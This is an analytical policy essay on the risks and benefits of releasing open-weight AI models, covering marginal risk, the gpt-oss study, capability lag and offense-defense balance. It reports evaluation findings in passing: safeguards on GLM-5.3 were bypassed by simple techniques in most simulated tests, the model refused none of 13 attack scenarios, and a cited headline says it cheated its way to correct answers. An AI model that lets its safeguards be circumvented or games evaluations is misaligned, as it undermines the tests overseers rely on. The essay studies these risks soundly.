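The three-point gap and most of the expert scores come from the model card, which covers the final version of gpt-oss. The experts' 20% on the long questions comes from the study, which used a slightly earlier version. o3 is also ahead on practical biology knowledge in the model card, so the one-point lead in the study probably means little.

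OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small because on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. They wrote that the results contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI also asked METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. One change was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting whose answers models could not have seen in training. gpt-oss clearly outperformed other open models on this test, which was some of the strongest evidence that the release would add something new.

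### What the gpt-oss study could not show

The comparison with other open models was uneven. OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training and, in biology, a web browser. None of the three rivals got the extra training, and only DeepSeek R1 had a browser, in SecureBio's tests. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the added risk was small. A fairer comparison would have required modifying every rival in the same way. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the amount of computing such tests need is one of the main obstacles to evaluating open models at scale.

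Other weaknesses could have led OpenAI to underestimate its model. The training data was limited, its cybersecurity part contained no real, previously unknown flaws, and the software around the model was simple. The team tried several other ways to improve the model's score on the hacking puzzles, but none added more than four percentage points. That is some reassurance, though an attacker might think of something the team didn't. Some of the results were also uncertain by several points, more than many of the gaps between models.

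Test scores don't give the probabilities in the formula. A model can answer questions about a laboratory procedure correctly without enabling a novice to carry it out. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model, comes closer to measuring marginal risk. But such a trial would have to use harmless tasks, and it would not show how many people want to cause harm.

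The estimate also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison. SecureBio compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, then the strongest open model available, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and once OpenAI added them to the comparison, gpt-oss no longer stood out. Its marginal risk had fallen because other companies had published their models first, even though gpt-oss itself was no safer.

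### Small steps add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk, given by Bengio and colleagues, is that a series of small increases can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable. Suppose each release raises the risk of a serious attack by 3% over the level left by the previous one. After five releases, the risk has risen by 1.03⁵ − 1, or about 16%, and after 24 it has roughly doubled. A regulator who allows an increase of up to 5% per release would approve all 24.

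Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, the total level of danger, because a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability without any single large jump.

Competition can increase the risk that releases add. GovAI found that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. The first careless release lowers the standard for everyone else, and each company that follows can claim to have added very little risk.

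The blog post *marginal risk is bs* objects that the concept of marginal risk has become an excuse for building dangerous systems. In an example from the comments, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and if one developer stops, it falls only to 96%. Each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is just 3.2 percentage points, although together they make a catastrophe almost certain.

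Marginal risk is still a sound measure for a developer that can't influence the others, since stopping alone would achieve little in this example. But a government that can stop all three, or developers that could agree to stop together, should look at the 99.2%. A developer's release may also encourage its rivals to release more, and its marginal risk should include that effect, though it is hard to estimate.

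### Fixed baselines and repeat tests

Developers can keep small increases in risk from going unnoticed by measuring every release from the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. In the example of five releases, the second release brings the total increase in risk to 6.1%, so it would fail a 5% limit measured from a fixed baseline.

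A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Once earlier releases have used up the 5%, a new model fails even if it adds no risk, and blocking it makes nobody safer. A regulator therefore needs to know both the absolute risk and the marginal risk. While the absolute risk is under the limit, the regulator could allow a release that adds only a small risk. Above the limit, the developer would have to show that its model adds no measurable risk, and the government would have reason to strengthen defences or restrain the whole field. This approach is hard to apply because absolute risk is usually harder to measure than marginal risk.

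Repeat tests address the related problem of a developer making many small upgrades while relying on an old evaluation. In their framework for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, Tse and colleagues say that a developer should retest a model after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. They also want developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases calls for a different threshold. They would set a lower threshold for open weights than for hosted models, since anyone can modify the weights and nobody can recall them.

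Another part of the framework could bring the accumulation problem back. Tse and colleagues would require the most testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light testing for those well below them. But the best closed models keep improving, so an open model that is well behind them in 2027 might still match the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in 2026. The framework does have "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, but light testing might not reveal that a model had crossed one.

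### Profiles of likely misusers

An estimate of added risk also depends on who might misuse the model. With invented numbers again, suppose 1,000 untrained people want to start an outbreak, and a release raises each one's chance of success from zero to one in 100,000. Together they raise the probability of an outbreak by about one percentage point. Suppose ten expert groups already have a one-in-1,000 chance each. Their combined chance is also about 1%, but they add nothing to the risk from the release if the model doesn't help them. An evaluator who tested only whether the model helps experts would miss the whole increase.

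Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the misuser before they start testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. The description would cover the misuser's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Writing it first makes it harder for a developer to choose a convenient misuser after seeing the results.

Tse and colleagues use four broader groups: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the company that made the model. They point out that the groups can't be assessed separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then download.

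The assumed attacker in the gpt-oss study was a well-funded expert in machine learning, while OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices. The study is relevant to that threshold if the expert shares the modified model, which nobody could prevent once the weights were public. Wallace and colleagues noted that even assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice would have, so the study is better evidence of what novices could do with someone else's modified model than of what they could do alone.

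Attacker profiles make the accumulation problem easier to see, though they don't remove it. When developers use the same profile and the same tests, an evaluator can track how much more that kind of attacker could do after each release. The results can't be added up if one developer tests its model with novices in mind and the next imagines a state laboratory.

A precise profile doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing. It expected that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods. When tests can neither establish a danger nor rule it out, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

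## Estimating the benefits of open access and who gets them

The benefit of a release, like its risk, depends on what people already had, so the same release can be worth a great deal to one user and almost nothing to another. A clinic that had no model before gains everything the model does for it, while a clinic that switches from an equally good closed model gains the difference in price, minus the cost of switching.

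### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts and more than 270 organisations signed. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training a model themselves or paying top prices for every task. They expect more competition in chips, cloud services and applications. They also say that customers who hold the weights keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier.

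The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it releases them. But they think openness may make AI safer because more researchers can examine a model and develop safeguards, and because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to widen access to computing, pay for shared datasets and tests, and avoid "premature restrictions".

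Amodei replied on Anthropic's website three days after the letter's date. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights expand access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, "at least for some use cases". He also agreed that targeted laws and contracts are the right answer to abusive distillation.

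Amodei thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier, and that broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where carrying out an attack could be much quicker than developing a vaccine. He wants to settle such questions with mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei used the word "necessarily", but the signatories wrote more cautiously that safety "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. Both sides are partly right about safeguards. Outsiders can study a downloaded model more thoroughly than a hosted one, but nobody can install the better safeguards they invent on copies already in use. We would also learn less from testing than Amodei hopes. Tests can show what a model would do for an attacker, but whether defenders will make better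 use of the model than attackers depends on what people do after the release.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell the processors that run open models, signatories such as Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for hosting them, and DoorDash uses them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to list its shares. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Financial interests don't explain every position, though. Google and OpenAI signed despite selling closed models, and Amodei opposed a ban that would have protected his company from competition.

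### Lower cost

Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue produced the best-known estimate of the savings from using open models. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, described the aim as finding out how much value organisations lose by overlooking open models. The pair used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text), and open ones cost $0.23, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). New open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones. Yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Nagle and Yue calculated that reallocating demand optimally would cut average spending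 by more than 70%, saving about $25 billion a year worldwide (summarised by MIT Sloan).

The estimate is now out of date because many customers have switched. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, although their use was still growing in absolute terms. Open models handled 56% of tokens in August on a similar service run by the software company Vercel (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Developers on these services can change models easily, so the shares may be quite different in the rest of the economy.

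Open models were already much cheaper in 2025, so better quality probably explains much of the shift. The discount is smaller for the best open models. In September 2026, the strongest one trailed the leading closed model by three points on a benchmark index and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

A low price per token doesn't always make a task cheap. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), a benchmark on programming open models through their weights, the open model Qwen3.8-27B with long reasoning turned on wrote about ten times as many tokens per run as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A run cost $0.83 with Qwen and $0.61 with Sol. Turning off Qwen's long reasoning reduced its cost to $0.18 per run.

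Users can save a lot of money when a small model is good enough. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that another team spent an average of $2,988 on paid access to models to run a test of database software. An equivalent workload cost $6.96 with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on hardware rented by the hour. The two teams used different software, so the model doesn't account for the whole difference. The small model also did much worse than closed ones on audio.

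Part of any saving is a transfer from developers to customers. The developer of a closed model has to recover some of the training cost through its price, while a company that hosts someone else's open model may pay none of that cost. If every customer switched to open models, someone would still have to pay to train the next one. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to developers. Developers therefore publish weights mainly for longer-term reasons, and today's low prices may not last if those reasons change.

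### Who can run Kimi K3

Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in four bits, or half a byte, each:

*2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes*

A common type of data-centre processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights would need 18 of them (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot keeps some parts at higher precision and adds scaling factors to the four-bit numbers. Holding them therefore takes at least 20 processors, not counting the memory needed for the text the model is handling.

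Most of the model's layers contain 896 groups of weights, called experts, but use only 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This reduces computation but not memory use, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones.

Newer processors have more memory. AMD (2026) ran the model on eight of its own, with 288 gibibytes each, and estimated that the weights and one text of a million tokens would fill about 71% of the total. A company needs far more processors to serve many customers. Moonshot recommends at least 64, according to SemiAnalysis.

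An organisation that rents three machines with eight 80-gigabyte processors each, at an assumed $2 an hour per processor, would pay $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. According to Willison, hosting providers usually charged $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million it wrote when the model was released. If the organisation sends five tokens for each one it receives, the average is $5 per million. Renting its own machines then saves money only if it uses more than about 230 million tokens a day and the machines can handle that many. Few hospitals or universities would use nearly that many.

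Hosting gives far more people access to the largest open models than downloading does. Interconnected noted that Moonshot had so little computing power that it paused new sign-ups around the launch, so other hosts could serve the customers it had to turn away. Smaller models reach people whom hosting doesn't. Qwen3.8-27B's parameters, about 27 billion of them, would take up 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte each and fit on one good graphics card.

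| Way to use an open model | What the user needs | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on the user's own machines | Eight of the largest processors, or about 24 with 80 gigabytes each | Only the user |
| Kimi K3 through a hosting company | An account and a means of payment | The hosting company |
| A mid-sized model such as Qwen3.8-27B | A computer with a good graphics card | Only the user |
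| A very small model | A phone | Only the user |

### Privacy and local control

Few people can have both the best open model and full privacy, because most have to use a host. They can choose the host and the country it operates in, an advantage over a closed model with one owner. But they still have to trust the host to keep its promises.

Airbnb uses this kind of control. It runs its own modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on an American provider's servers rather than Alibaba's, and one of them handles about 80,000 support conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

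Running a model on the device also avoids network delays and dependence on a connection. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which can't wait even a few tens of milliseconds for a distant server and has to keep working if the connection fails. According to Mozilla, East African farmers can diagnose a diseased cassava plant with a phone's camera, even where there is no signal. These users may have no hosted alternative, so the price comparisons understate what they gain from a small model.

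### Research that needs the weights

A researcher who has a model's weights can examine and alter its internal calculations and see what changes. A saved copy also lets others repeat an experiment after the developer has moved on to a newer version.

James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) argues in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that open weights alone aren't enough for science. He says researchers can't study how training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions without that data. He adds that major advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from published research that others could question and build on. "Open weights answer 'Can I run this?'" he said, whereas open source lets people find out whether they can trust a model and improve it.

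Landay is right that research into the causes of a model's behavior requires its training data. If a model treats two groups of people differently, researchers may be able to use the weights to find where in the calculation this happens, but they need the data to find out which documents caused it. He goes too far in suggesting that outsiders can only observe an open-weight model "from the outside", since they can inspect and change its weights.

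The kind of research Landay wants depends on a few projects. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has shown that fuller release is possible. It trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Landay thinks universities should build leading models themselves, but most would need much more computing power than they have.

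### Competition and the concentration of power

Open weights increase competition among businesses that make products from a model. Anyone can build what Brookings calls a harness, the software that turns a general model into a product for a particular task, such as writing code. Competition between the models themselves is less even. *State of AI* (2026), a January study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that people used closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of lower-value work. A model that was 10% cheaper was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. Axios reported in July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models. These findings fit Amodei's qualification that open weights strengthen competition for some uses.

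Another argument for open access, besides its effect on prices, is that it limits the power of AI companies. Its supporters expect people to need advanced AI for much of their work, learning and political life. If a few companies own all the good models, they decide who may use them, on what terms and with which values built in. Landay adds that customers find it harder to leave the longer they stay, because the company accumulates their data and history. A government can also control a few companies easily, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Those companies may influence the government too, which is why Brookings warns of regulatory capture. Publishing the weights reduces these powers because no owner can withdraw or alter a copy that someone else holds. Zuckerberg makes much the same argument in his essay on the balance of power.

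The case for open access is strongest for people whose own government is the threat. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026, Journal of Democracy) gives the example of a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Closed models also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein has helped the Human Rights Foundation train activists to use AI, and describes software the activists have made with it, including apps for the families of jailed dissidents and a way to communicate when the internet is down.

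Gladstein calls open weights the only way a dissident can use AI without leaking information, but admits that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. Many activists would therefore need a powerful computer or a host in a country their government can't reach. A local model gives no protection if the police seize the laptop or have already put spyware on it. The government can also download the same model and use it to read intercepted messages.

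The main counter-argument is that control over AI comes from computing power, whether or not the weights are open. Suppose an activist group has one machine with eight large processors, enough to run one copy of Kimi K3, and a security ministry has 80,000 processors, enough to run 10,000 copies. Publishing the weights gives both the same model, but the ministry can do 10,000 times as much with it. Training the next model takes even more computing power. Amodei thinks authoritarian governments could use superior AI for permanent military dominance or repression, and that it doesn't matter whether they publish the weights. He would rather stop them from getting advanced chips.

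One copy of a model is enough to translate a leaked document or plan a protest, no matter how many copies the ministry runs. Extra computing matters more in surveillance and hacking, where a government can use it to read more messages or try more attacks. Open weights therefore effectively limit the power of a model's owner but do little to limit the power of whoever owns the most processors. The signatories of the July letter partly recognise this, since they also ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing.

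### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Britain has no frontier model of its own. When the US directive of June 2026 took Anthropic's models offline, the British government asked for an exemption and did not get one, according to The Next Web. The Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office later ordered an urgent review of what would happen to the economy and national security if British consumers and businesses lost access to frontier models (summarised in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem*, 2026). A July report by members of Parliament had already warned about relying on allies for critical technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*. *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, adds that the United States has asked AI companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

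Open weights offer Britain partial insurance against losing access to foreign models. It could download Kimi K3 now and keep running it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but it would need enough computing power, which is in short supply. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some British data centre projects face waits of 15 years for a grid connection, and industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge therefore recommended combining open-source development with public computing and adoption by public institutions. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a UK Parliament committee that Britain should instead "build leverage in the stack", meaning strength in some parts of the AI supply chain, because building every part at home would mean compromising on access to the best models.

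American politicians have the opposite worry. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and that the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance. They also found that much of the use is hard to track, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products.

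The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen also report that Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, that licences are becoming stricter, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

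The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. According to the committees, replacing a model can take months of work, whereas removing the network equipment took years. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, the copies these companies hold would still work. They would lose future improvements, which matters because a model can fall behind within months, but they could switch to another supplier's. The difficulty of tracing models is a stronger argument, since a company can't replace a model it doesn't know it is using.

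Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees made 12 recommendations. They would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require a list of the AI components in a product, and support an American open-weight programme. A good American alternative would reduce dependence on Chinese models without taking anything away from the companies that now save money by using them. A ban would impose costs on federal contractors immediately, even if no equally good replacement existed.

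A user's independence also depends on the licence. Most American hosts of Kimi K3 need a contract with Moonshot, and Interconnected points out that this makes them easier to regulate. A court might treat a free download as an exchange of information that the government can't prohibit, but a contract is clearly a business transaction. If the government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, those hosts would probably have to stop selling access to the model, and their customers would lose it even though the weights were still free to download.

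## Working out whether a delay helps defenders

Most restrictions on AI models only delay the spread of a capability, because other developers reach it later and one of them eventually publishes the weights. The delay is useful only if defenders use it, for instance to repair software or stock medicines, and make more progress than attackers do in the same months. Anyone planning a restriction therefore has to estimate how long the delay will last and who will gain more from it.

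### How evaluators measure the lag

The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it first appears in an open-weight one. To measure it, evaluators run the same tests on an open model and on older closed ones, find the closed model with about the same score, and count the months between the two release dates.

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), applies this method to a model Z.ai published in June 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

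CAISI combines many tests into one score using item response theory, a statistical method that examiners also use for school tests. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time, and a model 200 points ahead solves it about 76% of the time.

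The method estimates how long ago closed models had the capabilities that open models have now, but defenders want to know how soon open models will match today's closed ones. The two periods are equal only if open models now improve as fast as closed ones did, and a sudden jump by closed models can break that pattern. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw such a jump in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate could not predict when open models would make the same jump.

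### Estimates from three months to ten

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests models on 70 short tasks and on a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The tasks range from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. The best-known network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks.

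The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index of general ability, with a separate version for cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates by date.

| Evaluator | What it compared | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Leading models up to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
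| Epoch AI | General ability | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree on little beyond the order of magnitude. CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than overall, while Epoch AI found a longer one. AISI thinks the cyber gap has narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's average lag for general ability grew by a month. The evaluators used different tests and models, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other, but a single figure is a poor basis for planning. For cyber, four to seven months seems a reasonable range.

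The lag also depends on how much computing each model gets. A Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks measured the length of task a model could handle by how long the task would take a human. Open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, The Decoder reported, and the length of task that leading models could handle doubled in about the same time. An open model could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could. But when GPT-5.3 Codex was given ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's rate of progress, that gain equals about ten months of development. If open models benefit as much from extra tokens, an attacker who pays for five times as many could already match the best closed models running on the smaller budget.

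Using more tokens may not cost much. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The saving was smaller with GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Why the lag differs by task

Some tests are too easy to show a gap. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced school mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, so a comparison based on those problems would have shown almost no lag. The scores were 41.7% and 80.1% on a harder, private CAISI test of moving a program from one programming language to another. They were 21.4% and 57.2% on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks.

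Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer trained it on similar problems, or on the problems themselves. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which could not have been in its training data.

The gap is bigger on long tasks than on short ones because a model has to plan, remember what it has tried and recover from mistakes. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the simulated networks because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing. AISI also ran fewer tests on these networks, so it treats the results as weaker evidence.

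The gap is widest at the most difficult step. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But it never gained full control over what the target program does, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which matters because an attacker who can easily retry needs only one success.

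### How distillation shortens the lag

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is part of the reason the lag is months rather than years. The first developer to reach a new ability has to find out which data and training methods produce it, and many attempts fail. A follower with access to the finished model can collect thousands of its solutions and train on them, which costs far less than the original research and doesn't require the first model's weights.

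A follower can copy only what the closed model shows its users, so distillation should shorten the lag more for some abilities than for others. Leading models write ordinary code for anyone who pays, but the publicly available versions refuse many requests to build attacks. A follower can therefore collect many examples of good programming but few of good hacking. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far on cyber exploits, and the shortage of hacking examples is a plausible reason. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards slow down developers trying to copy its hacking ability, as well as people trying to misuse it.

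Vetted access should lengthen the lag for the same reason, since only a few known organisations see the outputs. But Z.ai's next model had similar abilities to Mythos Preview within five months, even though Z.ai can hardly have learned much from a model that only vetted organisations could use. It could have learned from other closed models or done its own research. There doesn't appear to be a public estimate of how many months distillation saves, so a government that stopped distillation completely might gain half a year or very little.

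### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish by itself. GLM-5.3 was the first open model that might have caught up. Z.ai published its weights in late August after holding them for two weeks.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic staff, found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. That would make the lag for this ability a little under five months. Simple techniques that failed against Claude got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its own restrictions were justified. But CAISI had ranked the model similarly twelve days earlier, calling it the most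 cyber-capable open-weight model.

Epoch AI's estimate is less alarming. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The two findings can both be true, because Anthropic asked whether GLM-5.3 could do a particular kind of work, while Epoch AI's index averages performance over many tests. GLM-5.3 can probably do some of what made Mythos Preview worrying, but less reliably.

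The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but that comparison provides little information about Mythos Preview itself.

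Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code to see whether GLM-5.3 could find them. Code memorised in training helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous, so the results probably overstate GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws in unfamiliar software. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so the error may partly cancel out when evaluators calculate how far open models lag behind closed ones.

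Other closed models caught up much faster. GPT-5.5 came out about two weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, and sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. CAISI's figures are more mixed, with GPT-5.5 ahead on hacking puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%) but behind on ExploitBench (40.7% against 57.2%). However, GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers behind safeguards. The lag of open models gets more attention because defenders have until attackers can use such a model freely.

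If only one developer delays a release, defenders gain at most that developer's lead over the next one. For an open-weight developer, that lead can be very short. Kimi K3's weights appeared about six weeks after GLM-5.2, and the model was better at cyber tasks, so if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers would have waited only about six weeks for a more capable model.

### When both sides get better tools

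*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines what happens when attackers and defenders both put more resources into a conflict. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks, extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern the paper calls offensive-then-defensive scaling. In an invasion, larger armies on both sides help the attacker while the defender's line still has gaps, then help the defender once it has enough troops to cover the whole front.

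The earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, where the defender searches first and repairs what it finds, follows the same pattern. If each side independently has a 0.1% chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has a 10% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. When each side's chance per flaw is 1%, the attacker's chance of success is 63%, and at 10% the attacker is almost certain to succeed. The attacker's chance falls again only when both sides find nearly everything. With weak tools, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so the defender's repairs seldom remove one the attacker would have found.

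Releasing a better model to everyone could therefore make software more or less safe, depending on how many of its flaws people can already find. Nobody knows how many flaws a program has in total, so nobody can say exactly where it lies on the curve. Participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, which suggests that earlier tools had missed many. If so, much of the world's software probably hasn't yet reached the dangerous middle of the curve, and giving defenders a head start is safer than giving both sides the tool at once.

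The model assumes that defenders can fix whatever they find. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined that assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2020 paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. They argue that publication helps attackers more if they would not have made the discovery themselves and can use it. It helps defenders more if it tells them something new, brings in more people to work on a solution, and the problem has a solution they can spread easily.

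Computer security researchers often publish flaws because these conditions tend to favour defenders in their field. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying the habit automatically, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions, which are much harder to patch than software. If a new model imitates voices perfectly, for example, a bank can learn about the danger from the published model but still can't stop its customers from trusting a familiar voice.

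### Software flaws and engineered diseases

Applied to the two threats that dominate the debate, these conditions give quite different answers:

| Condition | Flaw in software | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers manage without the model? | Skilled ones often could | Only a few trained people could |
| Can many defenders use the model? | Yes, anyone who maintains software | Mainly laboratories, drug companies and health agencies |
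| Does a solution exist? | Usually, once someone finds the flaw | Sometimes; HIV still has no vaccine after four decades |
| How fast can it spread? | Hours to years, depending on who must install it | Months to years, because people have to test, make and distribute it |

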